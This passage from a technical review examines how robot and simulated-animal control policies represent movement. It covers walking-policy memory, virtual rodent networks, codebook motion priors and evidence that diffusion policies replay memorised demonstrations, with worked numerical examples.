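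Internal dynamics should produce low tangling, but so would a memory that smoothly follows the repeating motion of the legs. The stacking is not surprising either, because the policy receives the commanded speed as an input and the researchers chose the axis to separate the speeds as much as possible. Tangling increased when they added the previous torques to the observation, so the result also depends on the network's inputs.

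The study calls these paths stable limit cycles because the memory returned to its path within one to two gait cycles after a push. The evidence is a single push to one robot with all its sensors working. As the robot recovered its stride, its sensor readings would have returned to their usual cycle, which could have brought the memory back to its path.

### Walking policies without memory

According to Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, research on legged robots has largely settled on shallow feedforward networks, which have no recurrent memory to analyse. They studied these networks on the four-legged robot Spot, along with a variant called SimBa that adds normalisation and shortcut connections. Their Jacobian, $\partial a/\partial o$, describes how the policy's action changes when the observation changes slightly, whereas the Jacobian in the fixed-point analysis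 describes how a memory evolves.

They computed an effective rank from it. This is roughly the number of independent ways in which the observation influences the action. The effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of the total influence that belongs to the $i$-th way. It is 2 when there are two equally strong influences and near 1 when a single influence dominates.

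Across the whole stride, the two types of network had almost identical effective rank, at 9.85 for the standard networks and 9.77 for SimBa. But SimBa's effective rank was 1.36 higher with at most one foot on the ground than with three or four, while the standard networks' differed by only 0.11. SimBa policies also had roughly half the joint jitter in simulation and moved more smoothly on the physical Spot. Tommaselli and colleagues call this an association and don't claim that the rank causes the smoothness. The result is useful for the question of rhythm because it shows that a policy without memory can react differently in different parts of the stride.

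Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, found a similar sequence of phases in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with a feedforward policy. They recorded 5,000 steps, grouped similar body states, and chose the number of groups that made the next group easiest to predict. This gave ten phases that followed one another in a nearly regular cycle. The researchers describe the phases as something the policy acquired internally, but they grouped the body's positions and velocities, not the network's activations, so the phases describe the motion that the policy and body produce together. Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, extended the approach to two other simulated walkers and added actions to the data they grouped.

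Other policies get their rhythm from a clock signal. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated four-legged robot to trot and bound. The policy's inputs included the signal $(\sin 2\pi\phi, \cos 2\pi\phi)$, where $\phi$ runs from 0 to 1 over each stride. They measured how strongly each sensor reading influenced the actions and found that joint positions, the direction of gravity, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the influence. Policies trained with only these readings performed about as well as those trained with all of them. Even with the clock signal, performance or the success of training dropped sharply when key readings were missing.

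### Velocity and terrain in a blind policy

A policy's memory can also hold information that the sensors don't measure. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid and the four-legged Go1 to climb stairs without cameras or any other measurement of the terrain. Their policy contains an LSTM, then a layer they call the shared trunk, then two hidden layers that lead to the action. During training, a separate decoder had to reconstruct the robot's velocity, its next observation and the height of the surrounding ground from the trunk's activations. The finished policy runs without the decoder. It also receives a gait-phase signal, so its memory doesn't have to generate the rhythm of walking.

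Pan and colleagues fitted linear probes to the trunk and both hidden layers of the humanoid's policy. At each layer, they probed for both the true value of every quantity in the simulator and the decoder's reconstruction of it. They tested the probes in environments not used for fitting and scored them with $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

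| Quantity | True value | Decoder's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Body's linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Body's angular velocity | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Terrain heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Forward slope of the terrain | 0.66 | 0.93 |

*Probe scores ($R^2$) at the second hidden layer, immediately before the action output, of one humanoid policy.*

Both columns come from the same layer of the same policy at the same stage of training. The score of 0.54 measures how well a linear probe recovers the real terrain heights, and 0.92 measures how well it recovers the network's own reconstruction of them. The reconstruction is easier to recover because the decoder computes it from the trunk, which also feeds the hidden layers, so it leaves out anything about the terrain that the trunk missed.

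The slope estimate builds up through contact. In one trial, the humanoid's left foot hit the first stair while the true slope ahead was about 0.3 radians. The decoded slope rose to 0.175 radians at impact, overshot to more than 0.5 radians 0.42 seconds later, and moved towards the true value once the foot was supporting the robot on the first step, about a second after the collision. A purely reactive policy could combine evidence from several contacts only if its current observation still contained that evidence.

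These probes do not show whether the policy uses the terrain estimate, because Pan and colleagues did not overwrite the estimate and observe how the legs moved. A policy they retrained without the reconstruction task made less progress on difficult terrain, but retraining changes all the weights, so that policy differs from the original in more than its terrain estimate.

Another of their experiments comes close to removing sensory feedback from a walking policy. For one second, or 50 time steps, they replaced the policy's real observations with the decoder's predictions. When they made the switch while the robot was climbing steadily, the predicted body continued to move forwards with alternating legs. When they made it just after the first collision with a stair, the predicted posture collapsed. The decoder replaces the body and its sensors in this loop, and its predictions include the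 gait-phase signal. The policy could therefore have kept stepping steadily by following that signal, without generating any rhythm from its own memory.

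## A simulated rat that imitates real rats

Each network in the walking studies had only one skill, so those studies can't show whether a policy with several skills builds each one separately or reuses common parts. *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) examines a single network that controls a simulated rat in four tasks. The rat's body has 38 controllable degrees of freedom, touch sensors in the paws and a small camera on the head. Reinforcement learning trained the network to run along a corridor and jump over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice, with the taps 800 ± 100 milliseconds apart. The network received no task label, so it had to infer what to do from the camera image.

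Camera and body readings enter a recurrent module called the core. The core's output goes to one, two or three recurrent policy layers, which also receive the readings directly and produce the actions. The researchers blocked the policy layers' error signals from reaching the core, so it learned only from predicting future reward.

### Shared movements and separate strategies

To find out what each module represents, Merel and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, which compares how two descriptions group the same behaviours. They recorded 25 trials per task, sorted the moments into 50 clusters of similar behaviour, and averaged the activity of each layer within each cluster. This gives a matrix $X$ with one row per cluster and one column per unit. A second matrix $Y$ has the same rows, with movement features such as joint speeds as its columns. After subtracting each column's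 mean, $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ describe how similar every pair of clusters is. The score, called centred kernel alignment, is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2 \;\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

It is 1 when the two patterns of similarity match and 0 when they are unrelated.

For example, suppose a single unit has activity (1, 1, −2) for walking, running and rearing up on the hind legs. If head height is (−1, −1, 2), the score is 1, even though the unit's activity falls as the head rises. The score depends only on how the behaviours are grouped, and activity and head height are each the same for walking and running. If speed is (0, 1, −1), its score is 0.75, because speed and height are correlated across these behaviours. A high score therefore isn't enough to tell which feature a layer encodes.

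In the trained networks, activity in the policy layers matched fast movements (5 to 25 cycles per second) better than activity in the core did. The core's activity matched movement only moderately, and it matched slow movement best. When the same behaviour occurred in different tasks, activity tended to be similar in the policy layers but differed in the core. Networks with a single policy layer shared the most activity across tasks, perhaps because they had less capacity for separate versions of the same behaviour. Even the layers close to the output did not strongly encode forces.

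Merel and colleagues conclude that the core represents task-specific strategy and the policy layers represent movements that several tasks share. They point out that this matches how they trained the two modules, since expected reward depends on the task and only the policy layers learned to produce actions. The result shows that methods from neuroscience can recover a division the researchers already knew about, but it is weaker evidence that networks divide skills this way by themselves.

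The researchers then changed unit activity during the two-tap task in two trained networks, each of which had adopted a characteristic movement for reaching the ball. Clamping 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer to their average values disrupted one network's spinning jump. When they clamped core units instead, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the ball. At several numbers of clamped units, clamping the core also reduced success less than clamping the last policy layer. Disabling half of the last layer would probably disturb most movements, so the comparison with the core is more informative than the disrupted jump alone.

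The researchers also tried to trigger a movement. They averaged a layer's memory states over many natural spins and wrote this time course into the network during the two-tap task. This sometimes made the rat spin, and it worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. Overwriting the core rarely produced spins, but it produced short dashes like those the rat used when searching the maze. As with the injected reach, a successful spin doesn't show that the network had stored the sequence. Whether the rat spun also depended on its posture and what it was already doing, so the injected activity alone was not sufficient.

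Between the two taps, units in both modules peaked one after another, and the population activity rotated, as the walking robot's memory did. This sequence could be an internal clock for the 800 milliseconds, but it could also have followed the body's movements, which were much the same each time.

### Computing a command from a target

The simulated rat's movements didn't match those of real rats in detail, which made its network hard to compare with a brain. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024), in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*, trained a new network to imitate recordings of freely moving rats. At each step, the network has to move the simulated body from its present state towards the next recorded one. A function that computes the command for this from the present state and the desired next state is called an inverse dynamics model.

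For one joint that turns in a horizontal plane, the required torque is

$$T = I\,\frac{\omega^* - \omega}{\Delta t} + b\,\omega$$

where $\omega$ is the present speed, $\omega^*$ the desired speed after a time $\Delta t$, $I$ the limb's inertia and $b$ its friction. Let $I$ be 0.1 kg·m², $b$ be 0.5 N·m·s and $\Delta t$ be 0.1 seconds. To go from 1 to 3 radians per second, the joint needs 0.1 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 N·m. If it is already turning at 3 radians per second, it needs 1.5 N·m to overcome friction. If it is turning at 5 and should slow to 3, it needs 0.5 N·m. The target is the same each time, but the command depends on the present state. A forward model makes the opposite calculation: from a speed of 1 and a torque of 2.5, it predicts a speed of 3.

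The recording supplies the sequence of postures, so the imitating network doesn't have to determine what the rat does next. The recording corresponds to the stored list of positions in the reaching example, and the network corresponds to the low-level controller.

### Predicting the activity of real neurons

Aldarondo and colleagues had also recorded neurons in the real rats, in the motor cortex and in the dorsolateral striatum, a deeper region involved in movement. When the simulated rat imitated the same behaviour, its network activity predicted neural activity in both regions better than any feature of the real rat's movements did. They interpret this as consistent with both regions implementing inverse dynamics.

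The joint example shows why movement features might not fully predict a neuron's activity. A neuron that encodes torque would respond at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 in the three cases above, although the target speed is the same in each. Present speed alone doesn't determine the torque either, because a joint turning at 1 radian per second needs 2.5 N·m to reach 3 but only 0.5 N·m to stay at 1. The two speeds together predict the torque exactly, since with these numbers $T = \omega^* - 0.5\,\omega$. In a whole body, the torques also depend on posture and contact in ways that such a simple formula can't capture.

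However, a large network offers many nonlinear combinations of posture, speed and touch, and the activity of some neurons may resemble one of these combinations even if the neurons don't compute a motor command. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against simple encoding of movement features than for inverse dynamics. Almani and colleagues describe the result as a better fit than alternative representational models.

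In August 2025, Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues published a correction to *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours*. A bug in the last step of processing the recordings had periodically deleted spikes from some neurons. The quality filters then excluded many of these neurons, although the recordings had tracked them well.

| Number of neurons | Original | Corrected |
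|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the dorsolateral striatum | 1,249 | 2,654 |
| Recorded in the motor cortex | 843 | 1,177 |
| Predicted in the striatum | 732 | 1,788 |
| Predicted in the motor cortex | 769 | 1,095 |

*Neuron counts before and after the correction by Aldarondo and colleagues.*

The researchers repeated the analysis and reported the same findings, with effects of similar size. The new analysis includes more than twice as many striatal neurons, so the result no longer depends on the subset that passed the faulty filter. However, the extra neurons come from the same recordings, so the new analysis is not a replication.

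The network passes the target through a latent code, a list of numbers with some randomness in it. Changes in this variability from one behaviour to another predicted changes in the variability of the real neurons. The variability also made control more robust, which Aldarondo and colleagues consider consistent with the minimal intervention principle. Under this principle, a good controller corrects only the deviations that interfere with the task. Suppose the height of a paw depends only on the sum of two joint angles, which should be 90°. If both angles are 5° too large, the controller has to remove 10° from the sum. If one is 5° too large and the other 5° too small, the sum is still 90° and the controller can leave both alone, so variability can build up in combinations like this one.

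A policy's resemblance to a brain does not show how either one works. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) note in *The embodied brain*, a review of simulated animals, that causal claims in neuroscience typically require perturbations. Most existing methods affect either a few neurons or a whole region or cell type, but testing an idea about network dynamics would require precise changes to many neurons at once. They add that artificial networks often lack realistic connections and physiology. Researchers already knew that the simulated rat's policy turned targets into commands, because they trained it to, and its match with the motor cortex doesn't explain how its layers do so.

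### Passing movement through a learned code

An imitating network needs a recording to follow. To reuse its abilities in new tasks, researchers can pass all information about the target through a small code, and later let another policy choose the code. An early example is neural probabilistic motor primitives, which Merel and other colleagues introduced for simulated humanoids in 2019. According to *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026), they trained an expert network to track recorded motion, then distilled it by training a second network to copy it. An information bottleneck limited how much the second network's code could carry.

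*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* applies a later version of this idea to the simulated rat, in a system called SCAMPER. An encoder $q$ turns the body's state $x$ and the next five targets $g$ into a code $z$, and a decoder turns $x$ and $z$ into torques. Another network, the motion prior $p$, predicts the code from the body's state alone. Apart from a term that keeps the code smooth over time, training minimises

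$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x, g)\,\Vert\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the decoder's action $\hat{a}$ is from the expert's action $a$. The second measures how far the code departs from what one would expect from the body's state, so it penalizes any information about the target that the state doesn't already provide.

A second network makes it possible to estimate how much of this information remains. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained this network, the behaviour prior, to predict the encoder's codes from the body's state. The remaining gap between the predictions and the codes was 5.88 nats, compared with 14.35 for the motion prior. The researchers prove that such a gap is the sum of the information the code carries about the target, given the posture, and the prior's misfit, which can't be negative.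 The code therefore carries at most 5.88 nats, or about 8.5 bits, per step on average. This is enough to choose among roughly 360 equally likely alternatives but far too little to specify the torque at every joint separately, so the decoder has to supply the rest from the body's state.

The system can also move without targets. In 842 five-second runs at each noise level, the researchers drew a new code at every step from a prior based on the rat's current state. The rat mostly continued the kind of movement it had begun when they used the motion prior, but switched between kinds of movement when they used the behaviour prior. At low noise, the behaviour prior produced behaviour as diverse as that in the recordings. All the networks are feedforward, although their input includes the previous action. Feedback through the body keeps the movement going, as in the walking policies without memory.

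The training data came from one hour of a single rat's free behaviour and included no trotting or galloping. When the researchers trained new policies to match higher speeds by adjusting the motion prior's codes, the simulated rat trotted and galloped. Across 18 gait measures, its trot differed from that of real rats by an average of 1.19 standard deviations, compared with 11.01 for a network trained from scratch. A library of recorded sequences could not have supplied these gaits. But the new policies adjusted the code at every step, so they may have learned part of the gallop themselves instead of getting all of it from the decoder.

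### A humanoid with its codebook silenced

In *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation*, Belli, Modugno and colleagues (2026) replaced the continuous code with a codebook, a fixed dictionary of learned vectors. Their expert network made a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid imitate 27 clips of people walking, running, jumping and getting up after falls. They then distilled this network into a hybrid motion prior made up of a body-sensing encoder, the codebook and a decoder.

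The encoder computes a vector $z^{\text{prop}}$ from the current body readings $p$ and a summary $\eta$ of the previous ten. During training, a second encoder also receives the target and computes $z^{\text{ref}}$. The codebook only has to approximate the difference between them:

$$y = z^{\text{ref}} - z^{\text{prop}}, \qquad a = D(p, \eta, z^{\text{prop}} + \hat{y})$$

It builds the approximation $\hat{y}$ in eight stages, each with 1,024 entries. For example, if $y$ were the single number 7.3 and the first stage's entries were 0, 5 and 10, the nearest entry would be 5, leaving 2.3. If the second stage's entries were −2, 0 and 2, the nearest to 2.3 would be 2, so $\hat{y}$ would be 7, with an error of 0.3 left for later stages. For a new task, the researchers freeze the whole prior and train a policy that chooses one entry per stage, 50 times a second. One of these policies walked, sidestepped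 and turned on a real G1 without further training, though with visible oscillations.

When Belli and colleagues silenced the codebook in simulation by setting $\hat{y} = 0$, the robot kept its balance. It stood, walked and sometimes ran in short bursts, with no goal. When they set $z^{\text{prop}} = 0$ instead, it fell within a few steps in almost every run. They conclude that the encoder contains the ability to balance and walk, while the codebook modulates it.

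Silencing the codebook shows that balance and walking don't require a choice of codes. It doesn't show that the encoder holds those skills, because every hidden layer of the decoder also receives $p$ and $\eta$. The falls without $z^{\text{prop}}$ don't show this either. As the researchers note, removing it gives the decoder inputs unlike any in its training, so the decoder might fail regardless of what the encoder normally contributes. Substituting an average value of $z^{\text{prop}}$ would be a less disruptive test.

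They also trained separate policies with access to different numbers of codebook stages and commanded them to walk or run forwards.

| Stages available | Commanded 0.5 m/s | Commanded 1.5 m/s | Commanded 3.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.43 | 2.88 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.52 | 2.95 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 2.87 |

*Forward speed achieved in simulation, in metres per second, as reported by Belli and colleagues.*

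The jump at three stages more likely occurs because the additional entries let a policy sustain fast movement at the speed it was given than because the third stage contains running. The robot also ran briefly with no codes.

### Skill, goal or modulation

In the one-joint example, the code could hold a short-term goal, which is the target speed of 3 radians per second in all three cases, and the decoder would work out the torques of 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5. If the rest of the network keeps the joint at its present speed by default, the code could instead hold only the change in speed, which is +2, 0 or −2. Silencing a goal code would remove the target, whereas silencing a code for changes would leave the joint turning at its present speed.

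The humanoid's codes fit the description of a modulation, since the humanoid keeps moving when they are zero. SCAMPER's policies for new tasks similarly add a correction to the motion prior's code. The correction still represents a short-term goal, but relative to what the body would otherwise do.

There is less reason to call a single code a skill, because the humanoid's policy can choose a new code every 20 milliseconds and the same code produces different commands in different postures. Researchers could test this by holding a code fixed and starting the robot from many postures. If the robot walked every time, the code would at least be enough to select walking, even if the decoder held most of the skill.

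Whatever the result of such a test, the researchers built the bottleneck into these networks, whereas studies of movement features in VLAs search networks without such a codebook. Belli and colleagues also penalised the size of the codebook's contribution during training, which encourages the other parts to contribute as much as possible.

One of their comparisons shows how much the division depends on such choices. They trained two versions of the prior that differed only in how error signals passed through the codebook. Both copied the expert's actions almost equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.0013 and 0.0012. But the codebook's average contribution had a magnitude of 0.44 in one and 0.97 in the other, so the division between the code and the rest of the network was very different. Policies trained on top of these two versions to follow speed commands fell in 2.1% of runs with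 the smaller contribution and 10.2% with the larger.

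## A diffusion policy that reaches for a cup

The walking networks and the simulated rat gave little support to the idea of a stored plan. A robot arm that learns from a few dozen demonstrations is more likely to have one, because its network has more than enough weights to memorise them. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim that a diffusion policy memorises its training data, then finds the training image most like the current one and outputs the actions that went with it. They call this an action lookup table and think it explains why such policies work so well.

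This claim addresses why diffusion policies perform well on the robot even though they predict held-out demonstrations badly, which is normally a sign of failure. The policies typically have over 100 million weights but train on only 50 to 200 demonstrations, and engineers keep training them until they fit those demonstrations closely at the expense of held-out ones.

### From noise to a chunk

A diffusion policy starts with a chunk of random numbers and removes some of the estimated noise in each round. An example with a single number shows how this can lead to memorised actions. Suppose the hand has to pass an obstacle, and two demonstrations from the same observation moved it 1 cm to the left (−1) and 1 cm to the right (+1). During training, we add noise of size $\sigma$ to one of these actions and ask the network to estimate the noise. This amounts to estimating the original action from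 the noisy value $x$. The best possible estimate is an average of the two demonstrated actions, weighted by how likely each is to have produced $x$:

$$\hat{a} = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$$

To generate an action, we start at $x = 0.40$ with $\sigma = 1$. Each time we halve the noise level, $x$ moves halfway to the estimate. In the last round it moves all the way. (We leave out the fresh noise that some versions add.)

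| Noise level $\sigma$ | Current value $x$ | Estimated action $\hat{a}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

*Denoising one number when the demonstrations contain only −1 and +1.*

At first the estimate lies between the two demonstrations. As the noise shrinks, it moves towards one of them. A start at −0.40 ends at −1, and even a start at 0.10 ends within 0.001 of +1. A regression network trained to predict the action in one step by minimising squared error would output the average, 0, and drive the hand into the obstacle. A common explanation for the success of diffusion policies is that they can choose between several valid actions, an ability known as multi-modality.

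A real policy denoises every number in the chunk together, but the same mathematics applies. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang et al., 2026) summarises the theory that a perfectly trained diffusion model, given an observation from its training set, generates only the actions recorded for that observation. If only one action was recorded, every random start leads to it. The output for a new image depends on how the network generalises, so the theory does not determine it. He et al. studied this on a real robot.

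### Thirty cups

They trained a standard diffusion policy to grasp a cup with a robot arm, using one fixed camera and one on the wrist. They placed the cup at 30 evenly spaced positions, leaving a square in the middle empty. They recorded one demonstration per position so that the policy never saw two different grasps for the same position.

After checking that the policy could reproduce the 30 demonstrations, they tested it in four new situations:

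- The cup stood between training positions.
- They moved the cup slowly from one training position to another through the empty square.
- They moved it out of the fixed camera's view.
- They left the cup at a training position but added objects such as tape and a hammer, changed the lighting, or replaced the fixed camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

He and colleagues report that in every case the policy almost exactly reproduced one of its training sequences. With the cup between training positions, the movement closely matched one of the four neighbouring demonstrations. With distractors, the policy tended to reproduce the same one or two sequences. A policy that had learned how grasps vary with the cup's position should have blended neighbouring demonstrations when the cup was between training positions, become gradually worse as the cup left the area covered by the demonstrations,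 and moved erratically in response to the cat and the dog.

The policy can reproduce a recorded sequence and still fail to grasp the cup. He et al. claim only that the sequence it reproduced was a recorded one, not that it was the right one.

### The similarity score

To measure the resemblance, they compare each run $\tau^{(r)}$ with the closest training sequence $\tau^{(1)}$ and the second closest $\tau^{(2)}$:

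$$S = 1 - \frac{s(\tau^{(r)}, \tau^{(1)})}{s(\tau^{(1)}, \tau^{(2)})}$$

Here $s$ is the average distance between matching points of two sequences. A perfect replay scores 1, and a run halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5.

Suppose we have two demonstrations of the hand moving along a line in ten steps, one to a cup at 20 cm in steps of 2 cm and one to a cup at 30 cm in steps of 3 cm. The demonstrations are 1 cm apart after one step, 10 cm apart after ten steps, and 5.5 cm apart on average. If the cup is now at 24 cm, a policy that interpolates correctly takes steps of 2.4 cm. It is 2.2 cm from the nearer demonstration on average, so $S = 1 - 2.2/5.5 = 0.6$. A policy that replays the nearer demonstration scores 1 but stops 4 cm short of the cup.

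The conference version, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* (2026), adds two policies trained on the same data. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) outputs a chunk without denoising it. GR00T-N1.5 is a VLA that was also pretrained extensively on other data. The scores below come from Papernotes' web summary of the paper.

| Situation | Diffusion policy | ACT | GR00T-N1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
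| Within the training distribution | 0.935 | 0.465 | 0.783 |
| Distractors | 0.837 | 0.278 | 0.798 |
| Cup moved through the empty square | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.725 |
| Cup moved out of the covered area, to the side | 0.838 | 0.428 | 0.463 |
| Cup moved out of the covered area, to the back | 0.875 | 0.355 | 0.745 |

*Similarity to the closest training sequence, as reported by Papernotes.*

The conference paper concludes that the diffusion policy memorises, that ACT interpolates but performs poorly in unfamiliar scenes, and that GR00T interpolates and performs well in them. GR00T generates actions by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, so denoising alone does not produce strong memorisation.

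### An explicit table

If a diffusion policy is in effect a lookup table, a real lookup table should perform about as well. He and colleagues built one, the Action Lookup Table or ALT. It has an encoder $e$ that turns the two camera images, and optionally the gripper's pose, into a short list of numbers. ALT stores this list for every recorded frame $i$, along with the actions that followed. At run time it encodes the new observation, finds the most similar entry, and returns its actions:

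$$i^* = \arg\max_i \cos\big(e(o_t), e(o_i)\big), \qquad (a_t, \dots, a_{t+k-1}) = (a_{i^*}, \dots, a_{i^*+k-1})$$

If the best match falls below a threshold, ALT flags the scene as unfamiliar and the robot switches to a safe behaviour. The diffusion policy has no such signal, so it outputs actions for the cat just as it does for the cup.

The encoder learns by contrastive training. The researchers alter each frame in two different ways, for instance by changing the image, and train the encoder to give the two copies similar codes $z$ and $z'$ while separating them from the codes $z_j$ of other frames:

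$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(z, z')/0.4}}{e^{\cos(z, z')/0.4} + \sum_j e^{\cos(z, z_j)/0.4}}$$

Suppose the two copies have a similarity of 0.9 and there is one other frame. If that frame also has a similarity of 0.9, the loss is 0.69. If training reduces its similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.13. The formula doesn't include the robot's actions, so the encoder learns which images look alike without learning which actions to take.

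At the training positions, ALT and the diffusion policy both retrieved the right demonstration and grasped the cup every time. ALT took about 0.009 seconds per decision, compared with about 2.65 seconds for the diffusion policy. Its model used 45.5 megabytes of memory, compared with 5.3 gigabytes. However, ALT's table grows with every demonstration, and in a workshop version of their paper, He, Liu and colleagues write that ALT probably won't scale well to large datasets.

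Much of ALT's success depends on its encoder. A table that compared raw pixels also picked the right demonstration every time, but the robot completed only 63.3% of its grasps. Papernotes gives results of about 13 to 16% for encoders based on vision transformers, a type of image network that needs more data. A lookup table's performance depends on how well it measures which scenes are alike, and a diffusion policy's network would have to learn that measure.

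### Replaying and looking again

A robot that replays old actions can handle new situations well if it looks often enough. Suppose the lookup table contains one demonstration, in which the hand reached a cup 20 cm away in steps of 2 cm. Each entry pairs the visible gap between hand and cup with the next two movements. For gaps of 20, 18 and so on down to 4 cm, the movements are (2, 2). For a gap of 2 cm they are (2, 0), and for no gap they are (0, 0).

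Now we put the cup at 24.5 cm. The closest entry is the one for 20 cm, so the hand moves 4 cm, leaving a gap of 20.5 cm. The closest entry is still the one for 20 cm, so the hand moves another 4 cm. The gap shrinks to 16.5, 12.5, 8.5, 4.5 and finally 0.5 cm, where the movement in the closest entry is zero and the hand stops. It has reached 24 cm, which is close enough because the gripper is slightly wider than the cup. If someone pushes the hand back 5 cm on the way, the gap grows, the table returns an earlier entry, and the hand again stops within 0.5 cm of the cup. Every movement came from the demonstration, even though it included neither this cup position nor a push.

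The example works because the entries contain movements, indexed by the hand's distance from the cup. A wrist camera could supply something like that distance. If the entries contained target positions instead, replaying them would return the hand to where it went in the demonstration. The policy also needs to check the scene often, and ALT's speed is an advantage here. In a demo on the project page for *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, someone moves the cup and ALT immediately retrieves new actions.

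Like other policies that output chunks, this one reacts to new observations between chunks, but each of its chunks is a stored plan. In the earlier notation, it computes $R(o_t)$ each time it observes the scene instead of $R(o_0)$ once.

### Resemblance and retrieval

The experiment shows that the policy's actions resemble recorded ones. It is weaker evidence for how the policy arrives at them.

High scores at the training positions are not very informative, because any well-trained policy would reproduce the demonstration there. Scores at new positions are more informative, but in their conference slides, He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) count cups both at and between the training positions as within the training distribution. The score of 0.935 may therefore combine results from both kinds of position.

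The score for the empty square is also hard to interpret, because the diffusion policy's 0.690 alone does not distinguish retrieval from interpolation. A policy that interpolated perfectly while the cup moved along a line between two training positions would score 1 at either end and 0.5 in the middle, for an average of 0.75. The real layout has more neighbours than this, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable.

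Low scores are just as ambiguous. If the cup is at the centre of a 10 cm square with a training cup at each corner, a perfect blend of the four demonstrations ends 7.1 cm from each corner. Comparing that endpoint with two corners on the same side gives a score of $1 - 7.1/10 = 0.29$. ACT's scores of 0.28 to 0.47 could therefore come from skilful blending or from error.

ALT's equal success rate does not show that the diffusion policy looks up actions either, because two different mechanisms can pass the same 30 tests. In separate tests with distractors, the diffusion policy chose the wrong training sequence in two of the seven scenes, while ALT with its more permissive threshold chose the right one. If the diffusion policy does look up actions, it measures similarity differently from ALT.

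The claim that the policy finds the nearest training image "in a latent space" is about activations, but He and colleagues compared only outputs. One test would be to blend the activations for two training images in small steps and pass each blend to the denoising part of the network. If the network works as a lookup table, the output should stay close to one demonstration and then jump to the other. Researchers have overwritten activations in VLAs and found features tied to single remembered episodes, which is closer to the evidence needed to test the claim.

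### More examples and longer training

A toy experiment by He and colleagues shows that whether a diffusion model memorises depends on how much data it is trained on. They trained small diffusion networks to generate points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million weights reproduced its training points when it had 20 of them, and the same kind of network filled in the whole outline when it had 100,000. A network with about 146 weights produced something like a hexagon even with 100,000 points. The workshop version reports the same pattern with 3,000 points as the small dataset. He and colleagues expect that diffusion policies may begin to generalise as robot datasets grow, but they think this is beyond current practice.

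Chew Chia and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size with a better measure of copying. In their artificial task, each observation and each action is 16 numbers. One number in the observation determines four intervals, and the action's first number must fall in one of them. The other 15 are random, so a policy is very unlikely to come close to a training action in all 16 numbers unless it copies that action. With 1,000 training examples, a large share of the policy's actions at training observations were near-copies. With 100,000, the share was close to zero. The policy then used all four intervals, as the demonstrator did, even though each observation in the training data came with only one action.

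The policy with 1,000 examples also copied recorded actions less often as observations got further from those in its training set, though it still produced essentially one action per observation. By contrast, He and colleagues report that even the picture of a cat produced a near-replay in their cup experiments. The artificial task has no images and no robot, so it does not refute their result, but it shows that a policy can produce essentially one action per observation without retrieving a recorded one.

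Training time also matters. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained two image-based diffusion policies on a simulated threading task, each with 200 demonstrations that the other did not have. They then gave both policies the same held-out observations and starting noise. Two lookup tables built from different demonstrations would usually return different actions. Early in training, the policies' outputs became more alike, which suggests that both were learning something general about the task. Later the outputs diverged, and each policy's actions moved closer to its own demonstrations.

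On this and other tasks, Sun and colleagues found that a single attempt tended to succeed more often as training continued, but the chance that at least one of many attempts from the same start would succeed peaked earlier in training and then fell. The policies became more reliable where they already worked and lost rare successes from harder starting positions. The improvement in single attempts fits He and colleagues' observation that overfitted policies do well on the robot, but an average success rate can hide the loss of those rare successes.

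Chew Chia and colleagues think typical robot datasets are in or near the range where diffusion policies memorise. They recorded several actions for the same observation instead of asking for far more data. Policies trained on 10 observations with 100 actions each, still 1,000 examples in total, continued to copy, but from a set that now covered all four intervals. In a simulated truck-unloading task, the same approach produced more varied grasps.

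### Regression with the same networks

Retrieval would explain how a diffusion policy works, but not why diffusion should do better than simpler training methods. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow-matching policies, which generate actions from noise, with regression policies on 28 benchmarks. To make the comparison fair, they used the same network architectures for both and set the noise input to zero for regression.

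On most benchmarks, the two did about equally well. Flow was clearly better only on a few tasks that need high precision, such as Tool Hang. Pan and colleagues conclude that earlier comparisons had often given generative policies better networks.

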